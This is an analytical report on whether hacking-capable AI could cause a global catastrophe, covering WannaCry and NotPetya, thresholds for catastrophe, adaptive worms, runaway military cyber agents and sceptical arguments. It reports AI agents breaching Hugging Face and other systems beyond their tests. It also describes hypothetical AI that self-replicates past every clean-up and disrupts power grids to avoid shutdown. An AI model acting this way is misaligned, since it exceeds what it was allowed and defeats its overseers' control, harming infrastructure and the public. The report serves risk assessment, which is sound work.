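# Hacking-Capable AI as a Global Catastrophic Risk: Self-Spreading Malware, Infrastructure Attacks and Political Manipulation

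## Worms, exploits and the meaning of global catastrophe

Hacking-capable AI is AI that can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, either under a person's direction or largely on its own. Such systems already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Researchers disagree about the worst that such a system could do. Some expect expensive disruption of a familiar kind, and others expect a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

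The largest precedents, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, did not involve AI. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) judge that these were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. The way the attacks unfolded also illustrates most of the relevant terms.

### The worms of 2017

By 2012 at the latest, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use, in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. They then wrote an *exploit*, code that uses a vulnerability to take control of a system or disrupt it. Finding the flaw and writing the code took them nearly a year, according to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite. The exploit, called EternalBlue, was unusually powerful. It gave an attacker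 the highest level of control that Windows allows, without needing a password or a click from the user. It worked on about 400 million computers before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

The NSA used EternalBlue for espionage for at least five years without disclosing the vulnerability it exploited. During that time the vulnerability was a *zero-day*, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it and so had no *patch* (an update that removes a vulnerability). Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole a collection of NSA hacking tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

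The patch came out a month before the exploit did. Many computer owners had still not installed the patch by 12 May, 59 days after its release, when WannaCry appeared.

WannaCry was a *worm*, malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each one separately. Every infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for others with the same flaw, and infected those in turn. The *payload*, the part of malware that does the intended harm, encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. The code that spreads a worm is separate from its payload, and an attacker can have one without the other. In February, security researchers had seen an early version of WannaCry that could not spread; the attackers later added EternalBlue, which let it do so. EternalRocks, a third worm from the same spring, could spread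 but had no destructive payload. Its author built it from seven of the leaked NSA tools and shut it down within weeks, when the press took notice.

The WannaCry worm infected roughly 230,000 computers, including some in Britain's National Health Service, where the attack cost £92 million. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites this government figure to show how much damage such attacks can do. Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to reach an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address while studying the code, unaware that this would trigger a kill switch. Seven hours after the attack began, new encryptions stopped and the spread slowed sharply. The United States later indicted three North Koreans for making WannaCry. Citing the number of mistakes in the code, Hutchins has suggested that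 it escaped before its makers meant to release it.

The Russian state hackers behind NotPetya, which struck on 27 June, were more careful and had a narrower target. They first compromised M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and delivered the worm through it. Unlike WannaCry, which spread across the open internet, NotPetya moved only inside the networks it had entered. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit against unpatched machines. It also collected passwords from the memory of computers it already controlled and used them to log in to patched machines, so one unpatched computer could expose an otherwise patched office. The worm displayed a ransom note, probably as a disguise, since nobody could have decrypted the files.

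The worm spread beyond Ukraine because company networks cross borders. The shipping firm Maersk had computers in Ukraine that ran M.E.Doc and were connected to its network elsewhere, and the worm spread through that connection. It also hit many companies in Russia.

Neither worm used a zero-day. By the summer of 2017 the flaw was public and a free patch was available. The worms did their damage on computers whose owners had not installed the patch and on other computers connected to them. No computer would be patched against a worm that used a flaw unknown to the vendor.

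### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide what to try next. Its most obvious contribution to hacking is labour. EternalBlue took a year of scarce expert work, but someone with a capable agent can run as many copies of the agent as they can pay for. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it require different skills. According to Halstead and Righetti, the leading models of 2025 were strong at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, and AI's ability to exploit them improved dramatically in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

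An agent can also adapt. WannaCry and NotPetya carried a fixed set of methods and could do nothing to a machine if they all failed. An *adaptive worm* would use a language model to choose its method of attack for each machine, so it would have more methods to try. An agent may also attack systems its developers never meant it to touch. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

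People worried about the worst case mostly have one of three scenarios in mind. The first is self-spreading malware, in a larger or more sophisticated version of the 2017 outbreaks. The second is an attack on connected infrastructure and vehicles. The attacker targets *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as generators, pumps and valves, and the equipment causes the harm. The best-known example is the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The third is the manipulation of political systems. Attackers might use *hack-and-leak*, which means stealing private material and publishing it, sometimes altered, for political effect. They might also use an *influence swarm*, a group of AI-run accounts that coordinate while posing as separate people.

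### From a billion dollars to ten trillion

Whether any of these would be a catastrophe depends partly on what the word means, and Halstead and Righetti find little consensus in AI governance on how to define it.

California has one of the lowest thresholds. Its SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition also limits how the harm comes about. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a cyberattack counts if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, or if the model has evaded the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, a criminal who used a model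 to write a worm and supervised the work throughout could do far more than $1 billion in damage without causing an incident that meets the definition.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adopts figures close to California's: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI's internal standard is much higher. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

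That second document also grades models, by ability rather than damage. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, and three weeks later the company confirmed it. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the 2025 figures may not last.

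Other companies disagree about whether hacking belongs on the list. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers it, but Halstead and Righetti point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves out cyber risk.

Scholars of global risk who set a threshold set it higher still. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner described a catastrophe as a very improbable event that would do harm so great and so sudden that it seemed to break with everything before it, but he gave no number. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), would count a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escaped unharmed. They would not count one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, and they left the cases in between vague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway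 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a threshold near their upper figure, "several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential catastrophe is more severe than any of these. Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes this to be the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

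| Definition | People | Money | A $1 billion worm, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in AGORA | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | at the line |
| OpenAI, legal framework | more than 50 killed | $1 billion | at the line |
| OpenAI, internal framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | more than 100 times too small |
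| Chin | several million killed | no figure | no comparison in money |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | 10,000 times too small |

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, which matches California's figure but is only one ten-thousandth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, which is ten times California's figure but equal to the one Bostrom and Ćirković gave for a disaster too small to count. The same study estimates that worst-case versions of the two worms would cost on the order of $100 billion, still a hundredth of $10 trillion. These comparisons are only about size. No AI model took part in either attack, and the cost estimates include lost revenue and repair work, some of which might not count as loss of property under the California law.

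The definitions also weigh lives against money very differently. California's thresholds work out to about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, while Bostrom and Ćirković's work out to $1 million per death. The difference matters for hacking in particular because almost all the measured harm from the 2017 attacks was financial. Between California's definition and the highest one in the table, the money threshold rises 10,000-fold and the death threshold 200,000-fold. An attack that just meets California's definition through financial damage would therefore have to grow by a smaller factor to meet the highest one than an attack that qualifies through deaths.

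A subverted election fits none of these definitions well. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among the risks in its legal framework, but calls its approach exploratory and gives no levels of severity. A seizure of power that killed few people and cost little would not register on a scale of deaths and dollars, but it might still meet Chin's test of a disrupted political order, or Ord's test if the new regime could never be removed.

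From here on, "global catastrophe" means harm on the order of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars, unless another threshold is named. Ten trillion dollars is a little under a tenth of annual world output. The threshold is high because the purpose is to judge whether hacking belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. An attack that did a hundredth of this harm could still be the costliest cyberattack in history.

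## The case that hacking AI could itself cause a global catastrophe

Chin observes that most writers on AI risk do not regard cyberattacks as catastrophic in themselves, and cites one paper as an exception. Those who disagree think AI malware could differ from the worms of 2017 in two ways. It could take over many kinds of machine at once, including machines that can injure people or that keep them fed and warm. It could also keep finding new ways to break in, so that nobody ever got rid of it.

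### One worm, many kinds of machine

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted several dozen imagined disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is at fault. They placed hacking at the lowest level of power, "narrow AI", which covers systems that are good at one kind of task but lack general intelligence. They think AI at this level could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

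Their "narrow AI virus" is close to an adaptive worm. It has a rough model of its surroundings, adapts to different hardware and writes emails that trick people into installing it. They expected its language skills to be fairly primitive, but today's models passed that level long ago.

The paper argues that such a worm becomes a global risk if the hardware it can infect is found worldwide or can act worldwide. The more powerful the hardware, the fewer machines the worm needs. A handful of nuclear weapons controls would be enough, but it would take millions or billions of household devices. The paper considers aircraft with computerised autopilots, self-driving cars, home robots and factories that could release toxic chemicals. It also considers the failure of infrastructure as a whole. Power generation, transport and food production once ran without computers and are losing the ability to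 do so. If the computers stopped, people would go without food, heating and medicine, and nuclear plants and dams would become dangerous without maintenance.

Turchin and Denkenberger use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation. They conclude that a worm confined to one of these domains would not cause one. It would take many worms at about the same time, or a single worm designed for maximum damage and able to infect almost every computer. The scenario also depends on surprise, because antivirus companies could prepare for a threat that grew gradually, and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

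A worm could kill ten million people and still fall well short of ending civilisation, so their verdict on single-domain attacks does not settle whether such an attack could reach the lower threshold. They do not estimate the probability of any of this. They support the most important step, from failed infrastructure to famine and collapse, with two citations and do not analyse how long an outage would last. Their argument does get stronger over time, as the number of dangerous machines a worm could reach grows. They think an attack on billions of highly autonomous robots could cause extinction, but those robots do not exist yet.

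### A worm that outlasts the repairs

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described how an AI outbreak, unlike those of 2017, might not end. He wrote four vignettes about a future AI with superhuman skill at programming, hacking and persuasion, human-level planning and the ability to copy itself. His median estimate for the arrival of such a system was 2035. Catastrophe here meant extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the permanent loss of key infrastructure.

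Two of the vignettes involve hacking. In one, a government attacks a large but well-defined target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. Its AI hijacks computers to run on and makes smaller versions of itself to fit the weaker machines. The shrinking damages the safeguards that keep the attack on its target, and some copies end up with the goal of copying themselves everywhere. Those copies spread further than the ones that stay on target and soon outnumber them. They infect a large fraction of the world's computers and phones. People try to rebuild with every known flaw patched, but the AI keeps finding new flaws and taking over the new devices, so humanity permanently loses the use of digital devices.

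Nobody in this story intends a catastrophe. One faulty copy is enough, because the fault is what makes it spread.

In the other vignette, a user asks a model to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The model hijacks computers to collect more. It predicts that people will try to shut it down, and it disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems to stop them. Steinhardt did not think humanity would obviously lose.

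Steinhardt gave each vignette a 3% to 20% chance that something like it is possible. The chance of it happening is lower, since a sufficiently capable AI would also have to attempt it and succeed. Steinhardt also reported that hacking and bioweapons both turned out to be harder than expected when examined in detail, and that this moderately lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe.

The AI might struggle to find enough hardware. Steinhardt assumed that a copy thinking at human speed would need at most 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so about 2,500 copies would need 10¹⁸. But systems engineers whom Steinhardt consulted expected a large model to run about a thousand times less efficiently when spread over hijacked home computers, so the copies would need 10²¹. Steinhardt's highest estimate for a network of hijacked computers was just under 10²⁰. All the world's computers together could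 perform about 10²² at the time, so the AI would have needed a tenth of their capacity. Breaking into a small data centre looked easier, since 30% of the AI chips at one mid-sized firm would have been enough, but the owner of a data centre can turn it off. A security researcher told Steinhardt that infecting a large fraction of all computers might now be impossible, though a strong enough attack might still succeed.

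These figures are for thousands of copies of a very capable AI. A weaker AI needs less hardware, and the experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* ran on stolen computing power. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle to Steinhardt's scenario as written, but less of a problem for a more modest worm.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

The paper that Chin cites as the exception, Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), doesn't depend on any such advanced AI. It is about autonomous programs that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar fear that a state will lose control of one, either after deploying it or when it escapes during development. They criticize earlier writing on AI safety for showing that a disaster is conceivable without explaining how an AI would cause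 it, and they try to provide that explanation.

**AI already helps at nearly every stage of an attack.** Dubber and Lazar use a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final aim, and they cite an AI tool or a documented use of AI for nearly every one. For instance, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units use language models to research targets. The evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns laboratory prototypes, and some shows only that a human hacker asked a chatbot for help.

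The exception in 2025 was the last stage, where the program has to decide for itself what to do once it is inside. Dubber and Lazar called this "the weakest link". They conceded that AI had succeeded mainly in contests much tidier than real networks, and that a reliable, autonomous planner was technically possible but did not yet exist. They expected one because AI agents could complete steadily longer tasks, and they thought the remaining work was to join existing parts together. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review from Lazar's research group, adds that regulation aimed only at training the most advanced models might therefore miss the danger.

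Much of the missing planning ability has since appeared. According to Just Security, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about thirty targets. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* reports that in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, 1,200 OpenAI agents posted tens of thousands of updates to one another on an improvised message board, and that a second company, Modal Labs, suffered a similar breach. No person planned the Hugging Face attack, but it grew out of a test in which OpenAI had weakened the model's safeguards. It is also weak evidence about whether an agent could survive for months while defenders hunted it.

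**States want weapons aimed at power, fuel and water.** Dubber and Lazar point out that states already attack or threaten infrastructure, because the prospect of disruption and mass civilian deaths gives them leverage over rivals. They predict that any military agent would probably have the same targets. The choice of targets matters because it determines what an agent would do after its owner lost control of it. The Chinese operation of 2025 was espionage, and a runaway spying program would be much less dangerous than a runaway weapon built to cut off electricity.

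They also expect an arms race to push states into using these agents before testing them properly. They argue that a treaty would not prevent this, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot show its exploits to an inspector without making them useless. Instead, they recommend limits on proliferation, better defences and manual backups.

**Some states may want automatic retaliation.** A "cyber dead hand" would strike back without orders if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the network. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. The premise is speculative. They give no example of a government building such a system, and they note that nuclear-armed states have signalled a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions. Governments might be equally cautious about automatic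 cyber retaliation. A government that did build such a system would want an agent that worked without instructions and that an enemy could not disable, which would also make the agent hard for the government itself to stop.

**Software needs no fuel or ammunition.** A robotic weapon that escapes control soon runs out of both, so Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. Software can run without either, but it needs electricity, working computers and a network. An agent that blacked out a region would shut down many of the machines it was using there and would survive only if it had copies elsewhere.

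**An AI agent copied across many machines would be hard to remove.** Dubber and Lazar call replication the decisive difference between a rogue cyber agent and a rogue robot, and this premise is the most important one in the argument that the harm could be catastrophic rather than just serious. An agent could divide its model among many computers, keep duplicates of every piece and rebuild whatever defenders removed. Defenders could not be sure they had finished until they had found every fragment. The agent might stay quiet for long periods and attack infrastructure only occasionally. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing it completely could mean re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications.

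Later work supports some of this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent starts to replicate outside the system that launched it. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored computer cluster. It also cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Such measures would themselves do enormous damage, so removing an agent might cause a catastrophe even if its own attacks stayed modest. Governments would also have to agree on whose agent it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need.

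Dubber and Lazar admit that a model divided among distant computers would run slowly, which would limit how quickly and quietly it could act. They call this an engineering hurdle that a well-funded state might overcome within a few years. The thousandfold loss that Steinhardt's engineers expected suggests how difficult the problem was in 2023.

They also answer the objection that defenders would notice such large files being moved. In four major breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected promptly. An agent could also keep full copies on only a few powerful machines. The breaches are good evidence that defenders can miss a large transfer for a while. But investigators eventually discovered all four, so the breaches are weaker evidence that an agent could stay hidden indefinitely.

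### How persistent harm would have to add up

Dubber and Lazar do not estimate deaths or losses. They take their definition of catastrophe from Posner, who places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, about a fortieth of the ten million deaths this report uses as a threshold for global catastrophe. A rogue agent could therefore cause a catastrophe by Dubber and Lazar's definition and still fall far short of that threshold.

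*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets an even lower threshold for "catastrophic" harm, at $20 billion in economic damage a year. Its published comments include the claim that attacks involving AI already cause far more damage than that, and the view that people could probably recover from attacks by AI agents if they prepare.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised by pointing out that WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage with no ability to adapt. This is a fair reply about brittleness, but neither worm caused close to $10 trillion in damage.

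An agent that survived every clean-up could in principle do that much damage through repeated attacks. If each attack did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did, a thousand attacks would add up to $10 trillion. That would take about nineteen years at one attack a week, or less than three years at one a day.

This arithmetic assumes that the thousandth attack does as much damage as the first. In practice, operators would disconnect equipment or go back to running it by hand, and each exploit would become less useful as people patched the flaw behind it. To cause $10 trillion in damage this way, an agent would have to spend years finding new vulnerabilities faster than people could patch or work around them. Steinhardt's vignette assumes an AI that can do this. Dubber and Lazar offer evidence that an agent could be hard to remove, but none on whether it could keep up that rate of damage.

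## The case that the damage would be severe but limited

People who doubt that hacking could cause a global catastrophe point to the damage it has done so far. Hackers, some with the resources of a state, have attacked computers on a large scale for more than 25 years. On the fullest count available, no single attack has done as much as $100 billion in damage.

In *Rewriting History* (2026), Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who also works in reinsurance (insurance for insurers), listed every large cyber event since 1998 that he could find. An event qualifies if it cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims, so the list excludes attacks on a single victim, however expensive.

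Twenty-four events qualify, the latest from 2024, and together they cost about $356 billion, compared with $320 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone. The largest, the SoBig worm of 2003, cost $73 billion. An event would have to cost nearly 140 times as much to reach $10 trillion.

The losses also seem to be shrinking. Fourteen of the events, and 82% of the total cost, date from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer conceded in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that such events may be getting more frequent, after four in 16 months, but those four together cost only $5.7 billion. He concludes that economies can absorb this kind of harm, and that governments should focus less on preventing attacks and more on recovering from them.

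### How good the numbers are

Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of his estimates come from popular "ten worst viruses" articles, which give no method. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and called this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His list also includes the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack.

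Halstead and Righetti criticise the early damage estimates more harshly. They point out that estimates for SoBig alone ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at one congressional hearing in 2003. Johansmeyer uses $37 billion, or $73 billion after adjusting for inflation. Many of the largest early figures come from Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of inflating its numbers to attract customers. Mi2g's data imply that annual damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found a 1.6-fold rise. At the survey's rate of growth, damage in 2003 would be $4 billion instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

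If they are right, Johansmeyer's main point gets stronger, because past attacks did even less harm than he thinks, but his claim that losses have declined gets weaker. His figures average about $42 billion a year up to 2004 and $3 billion a year since. If the early figures are ten times too high, the fall is only from about $4 billion a year to $3 billion. The same problem explains a disagreement about NotPetya, which ranks tenth on the list. Johansmeyer denies in *Surprising stats* that it was the costliest cyberattack in history, whereas Halstead and Righetti think it plausibly was.

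Even with better data, 27 years is a short time in which to look for rare events. If a $10 trillion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 76% chance of seeing none in that time. The sizes of the attacks that did happen are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe, since none came close to that scale, but they reflect the attackers and tools of those years.

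### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar at ETH Zürich, offered an explanation for why large attacks have achieved so little. He argued that hacking, like older forms of sabotage and spying, is weak because it depends on secrecy. The attacker gets inside a system that somebody else built and turns it against its owner. An owner who notices can delete the malware and patch the flaw, so discovery usually ends the operation.

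The need for secrecy forces attackers to trade off three things:

- **Speed** is how quickly an operation goes from its start to its effects.
- **Intensity** covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are.
- **Control** is the attacker's command of the hijacked system and of the consequences.

Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, scale and precision. A hacker in a hurry spends less time studying the target and makes more mistakes. Targeting more machines makes it more likely that some victim will notice. Precision takes long preparation and usually means fewer targets. Stuxnet, which was carefully calibrated to damage one plant, took five years to develop. It still spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it.

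Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. He expected the constraints to be unusually weak there, because the hackers were highly skilled and much of Ukraine's industry ran on Russian technology. Four of the five operations were:

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, over within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption, over within 6 hours |
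| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption, over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with collateral damage |

He judged the strategic value of the election and power-grid attacks to be negligible. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. If so, a government in a crisis would have good reason to choose another weapon.

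NotPetya fits the theory, since it was fast and widespread and its makers lost control of it. But it also caused by far the most expensive damage of any operation in the table. The trilemma explains why cyber operations disappoint governments, but a disappointing operation can still do enormous damage. An attacker who wants indiscriminate destruction loses little by giving up control, and nobody would control a runaway agent of the kind Dubber and Lazar fear.

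### How far AI loosens the trade-off

Maschmeyer's trade-off applies when nothing else changes, including the attacker's skill. He acknowledges that hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and lucky might escape it. Although AI can't provide the luck, it can make the skill much easier to obtain.

Preparing an attack can take months because people have to learn how a target works and then write code to exploit it. AI agents now do much of this work, as in the Chinese campaign of 2025, and many copies can do it at once. An attacker with good agents could probably hit the same targets sooner, or more targets in the same time.

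Control is harder to gain with more computing power. Attacking more victims still creates more chances of discovery, especially if defenders use AI to look for intruders. A foreign power grid may also respond to tampering in ways the attacker did not foresee, and more computing power does not provide an exact copy to practise on. The operator of an adaptive worm would also not know in advance what it would do on each machine. Even malware that follows fixed instructions can be hard to predict. The Morris worm of 1988 was supposed to be a harmless tool for mapping networks, but it caused massive disruption across the early internet.

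AI probably increases the speed and intensity of cyberattacks more than it improves control over them. This is a modest improvement for a state that wants a precise weapon, but for everyone else it may be worse than a tool that improved all three, because fast, widespread and poorly controlled attacks are the most likely to cause an accident. An AI-run operation that was fast and large and did only what its owner intended would be clear evidence against the trilemma. The Chinese campaign doesn't qualify, because its purpose was espionage and it didn't need to cause major disruption.

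### Wiping and restoring

The damage from an attack also depends on how long its effects last. Johansmeyer calls reversibility a natural constraint on cyber losses and contrasts them with the losses from Hurricane Ida. The storm left tens of thousands of separate places in need of physical repair, and crews may have to clear debris to reach such sites. After a cyberattack, a company can often wipe an infected computer, reload it from a backup, and repeat the process on the next thousand. Halstead and Righetti likewise doubt that cleaning 100 million machines would cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million.

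Malware also rarely kills anyone directly. An attack that encrypts files leads to deaths only if it interrupts something else, such as surgery or the supply of clean water, and staff may have time to switch to paper or manual controls. Ten million deaths therefore seem even less likely than $10 trillion in losses.

The argument is strongest for attacks on backed-up data. Halstead and Righetti cite a Ukrainian official who said that NotPetya knocked out about 10% of the country's computers and that about half of those were beyond repair. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, which can't be restored from a backup. And cleaning a machine helps only if the attacker can't take it over again. Johansmeyer's evidence comes from attacks that ended, so it can't rule out the persistent agents described by Steinhardt and by Dubber and Lazar, though it does show that such agents would have to be very different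 from past malware.

### Slow institutions

Some doubters think the pace of harm depends less on what AI can do than on how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they called "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use of AI lags decades behind invention.

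Their position has shifted somewhat since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence.

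On this view, attackers will have less to hijack if hospitals and power companies are slow to put equipment under the control of networked AI. But adoption may not be slow. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

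The view is much less reassuring about attackers. A criminal gang doesn't need a regulator's approval or a procurement process to start using a new model. The slow institutions are mostly defenders, like the organisations that hadn't patched their systems when WannaCry hit, so institutional delay can make an attack worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether an exploit works, so their analysis gives little reason to expect slow progress at breaking into computers. Turning thousands of break-ins into a lasting catastrophe is a much more open-ended task, so their scepticism is more convincing there.

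### Attackers who held back

A more serious problem with Johansmeyer's record than bad data is that few of the attackers in it were trying to do as much damage as they could, and some of those who tried made mistakes. SoBig, the costliest worm on his list, was apparently a way to make money from spam. SQL Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes in 2003, but it had no destructive payload and did its damage by flooding networks with traffic. The SirCam worm did have destructive code, but a bug stopped part of it from working. A Ukrainian criminal group infected millions of computers with the Conficker worm but never used them for a significant attack, because it feared prosecution.

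States have been far more skilled than most of these people, yet Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the losses from state attacks at only $40 billion over 26 years. The total alone doesn't show whether cyberweapons are weak or governments have seldom wanted to cause indiscriminate economic damage.

Halstead and Righetti make the same objection about 2017, when a kill switch, a focus on Ukraine and an available patch limited the damage. AI could help attackers avoid coding errors and find flaws that have no patch. Attackers have rarely been both skilled and reckless, but cheap AI could make this more common by giving powerful exploits to people who want the widest possible destruction and have so far lacked the skill to cause it.

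This is a strong reason not to treat $73 billion, or any other figure in the record, as an upper limit, but a weaker reason to expect $10 trillion. Halstead and Righetti's worst case for the 2017 worms, without the mistakes and restraint that limited them, is on the order of $100 billion, and they think better security might reduce the damage today. Reaching $10 trillion would take a further hundredfold increase, which would have to come from something the 2017 worms lacked, such as the ability to survive every clean-up or to disable the equipment that keeps people alive.

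## The case that hacking is most dangerous as a step to other catastrophes

On a third view, the missing hundredfold increase could come from a far worse catastrophe that hacking starts, such as a nuclear war or the capture of a government, even if the hacking itself does limited damage. An attacker might set off a nuclear war with one intrusion into the wrong network, without needing an exploit that works on 400 million computers.

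The weakness of this view is that several things have to go wrong in sequence. If a route has four steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole route has about a 6% chance. No route can be more likely than its least likely step, so it helps to identify that step for each route.

### From an intrusion to a nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states rely on computers to detect an incoming attack, inform their leaders and pass on orders. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) examined how these systems could fail, working with a group of former officials and military leaders convened by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. They found it more credible that a hacker could cause a mistake than send a false launch order. In one of their scenarios, American early-warning screens show many incoming missiles during a crisis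 with Russia, and the president has minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

Computers have produced such warnings without being hacked. In 1980 a faulty chip caused American systems to report an attack, and in 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five missiles. Neither country launched weapons in response. When Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote, no government had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems.

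A state that discovers a rival's intrusion into its military network during a crisis could conclude that someone is about to disable its nuclear forces, even if the intruder has faked nothing. It might then threaten to use those forces, or use them, while it still can. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, described three mistakes that could lead a government to that conclusion.

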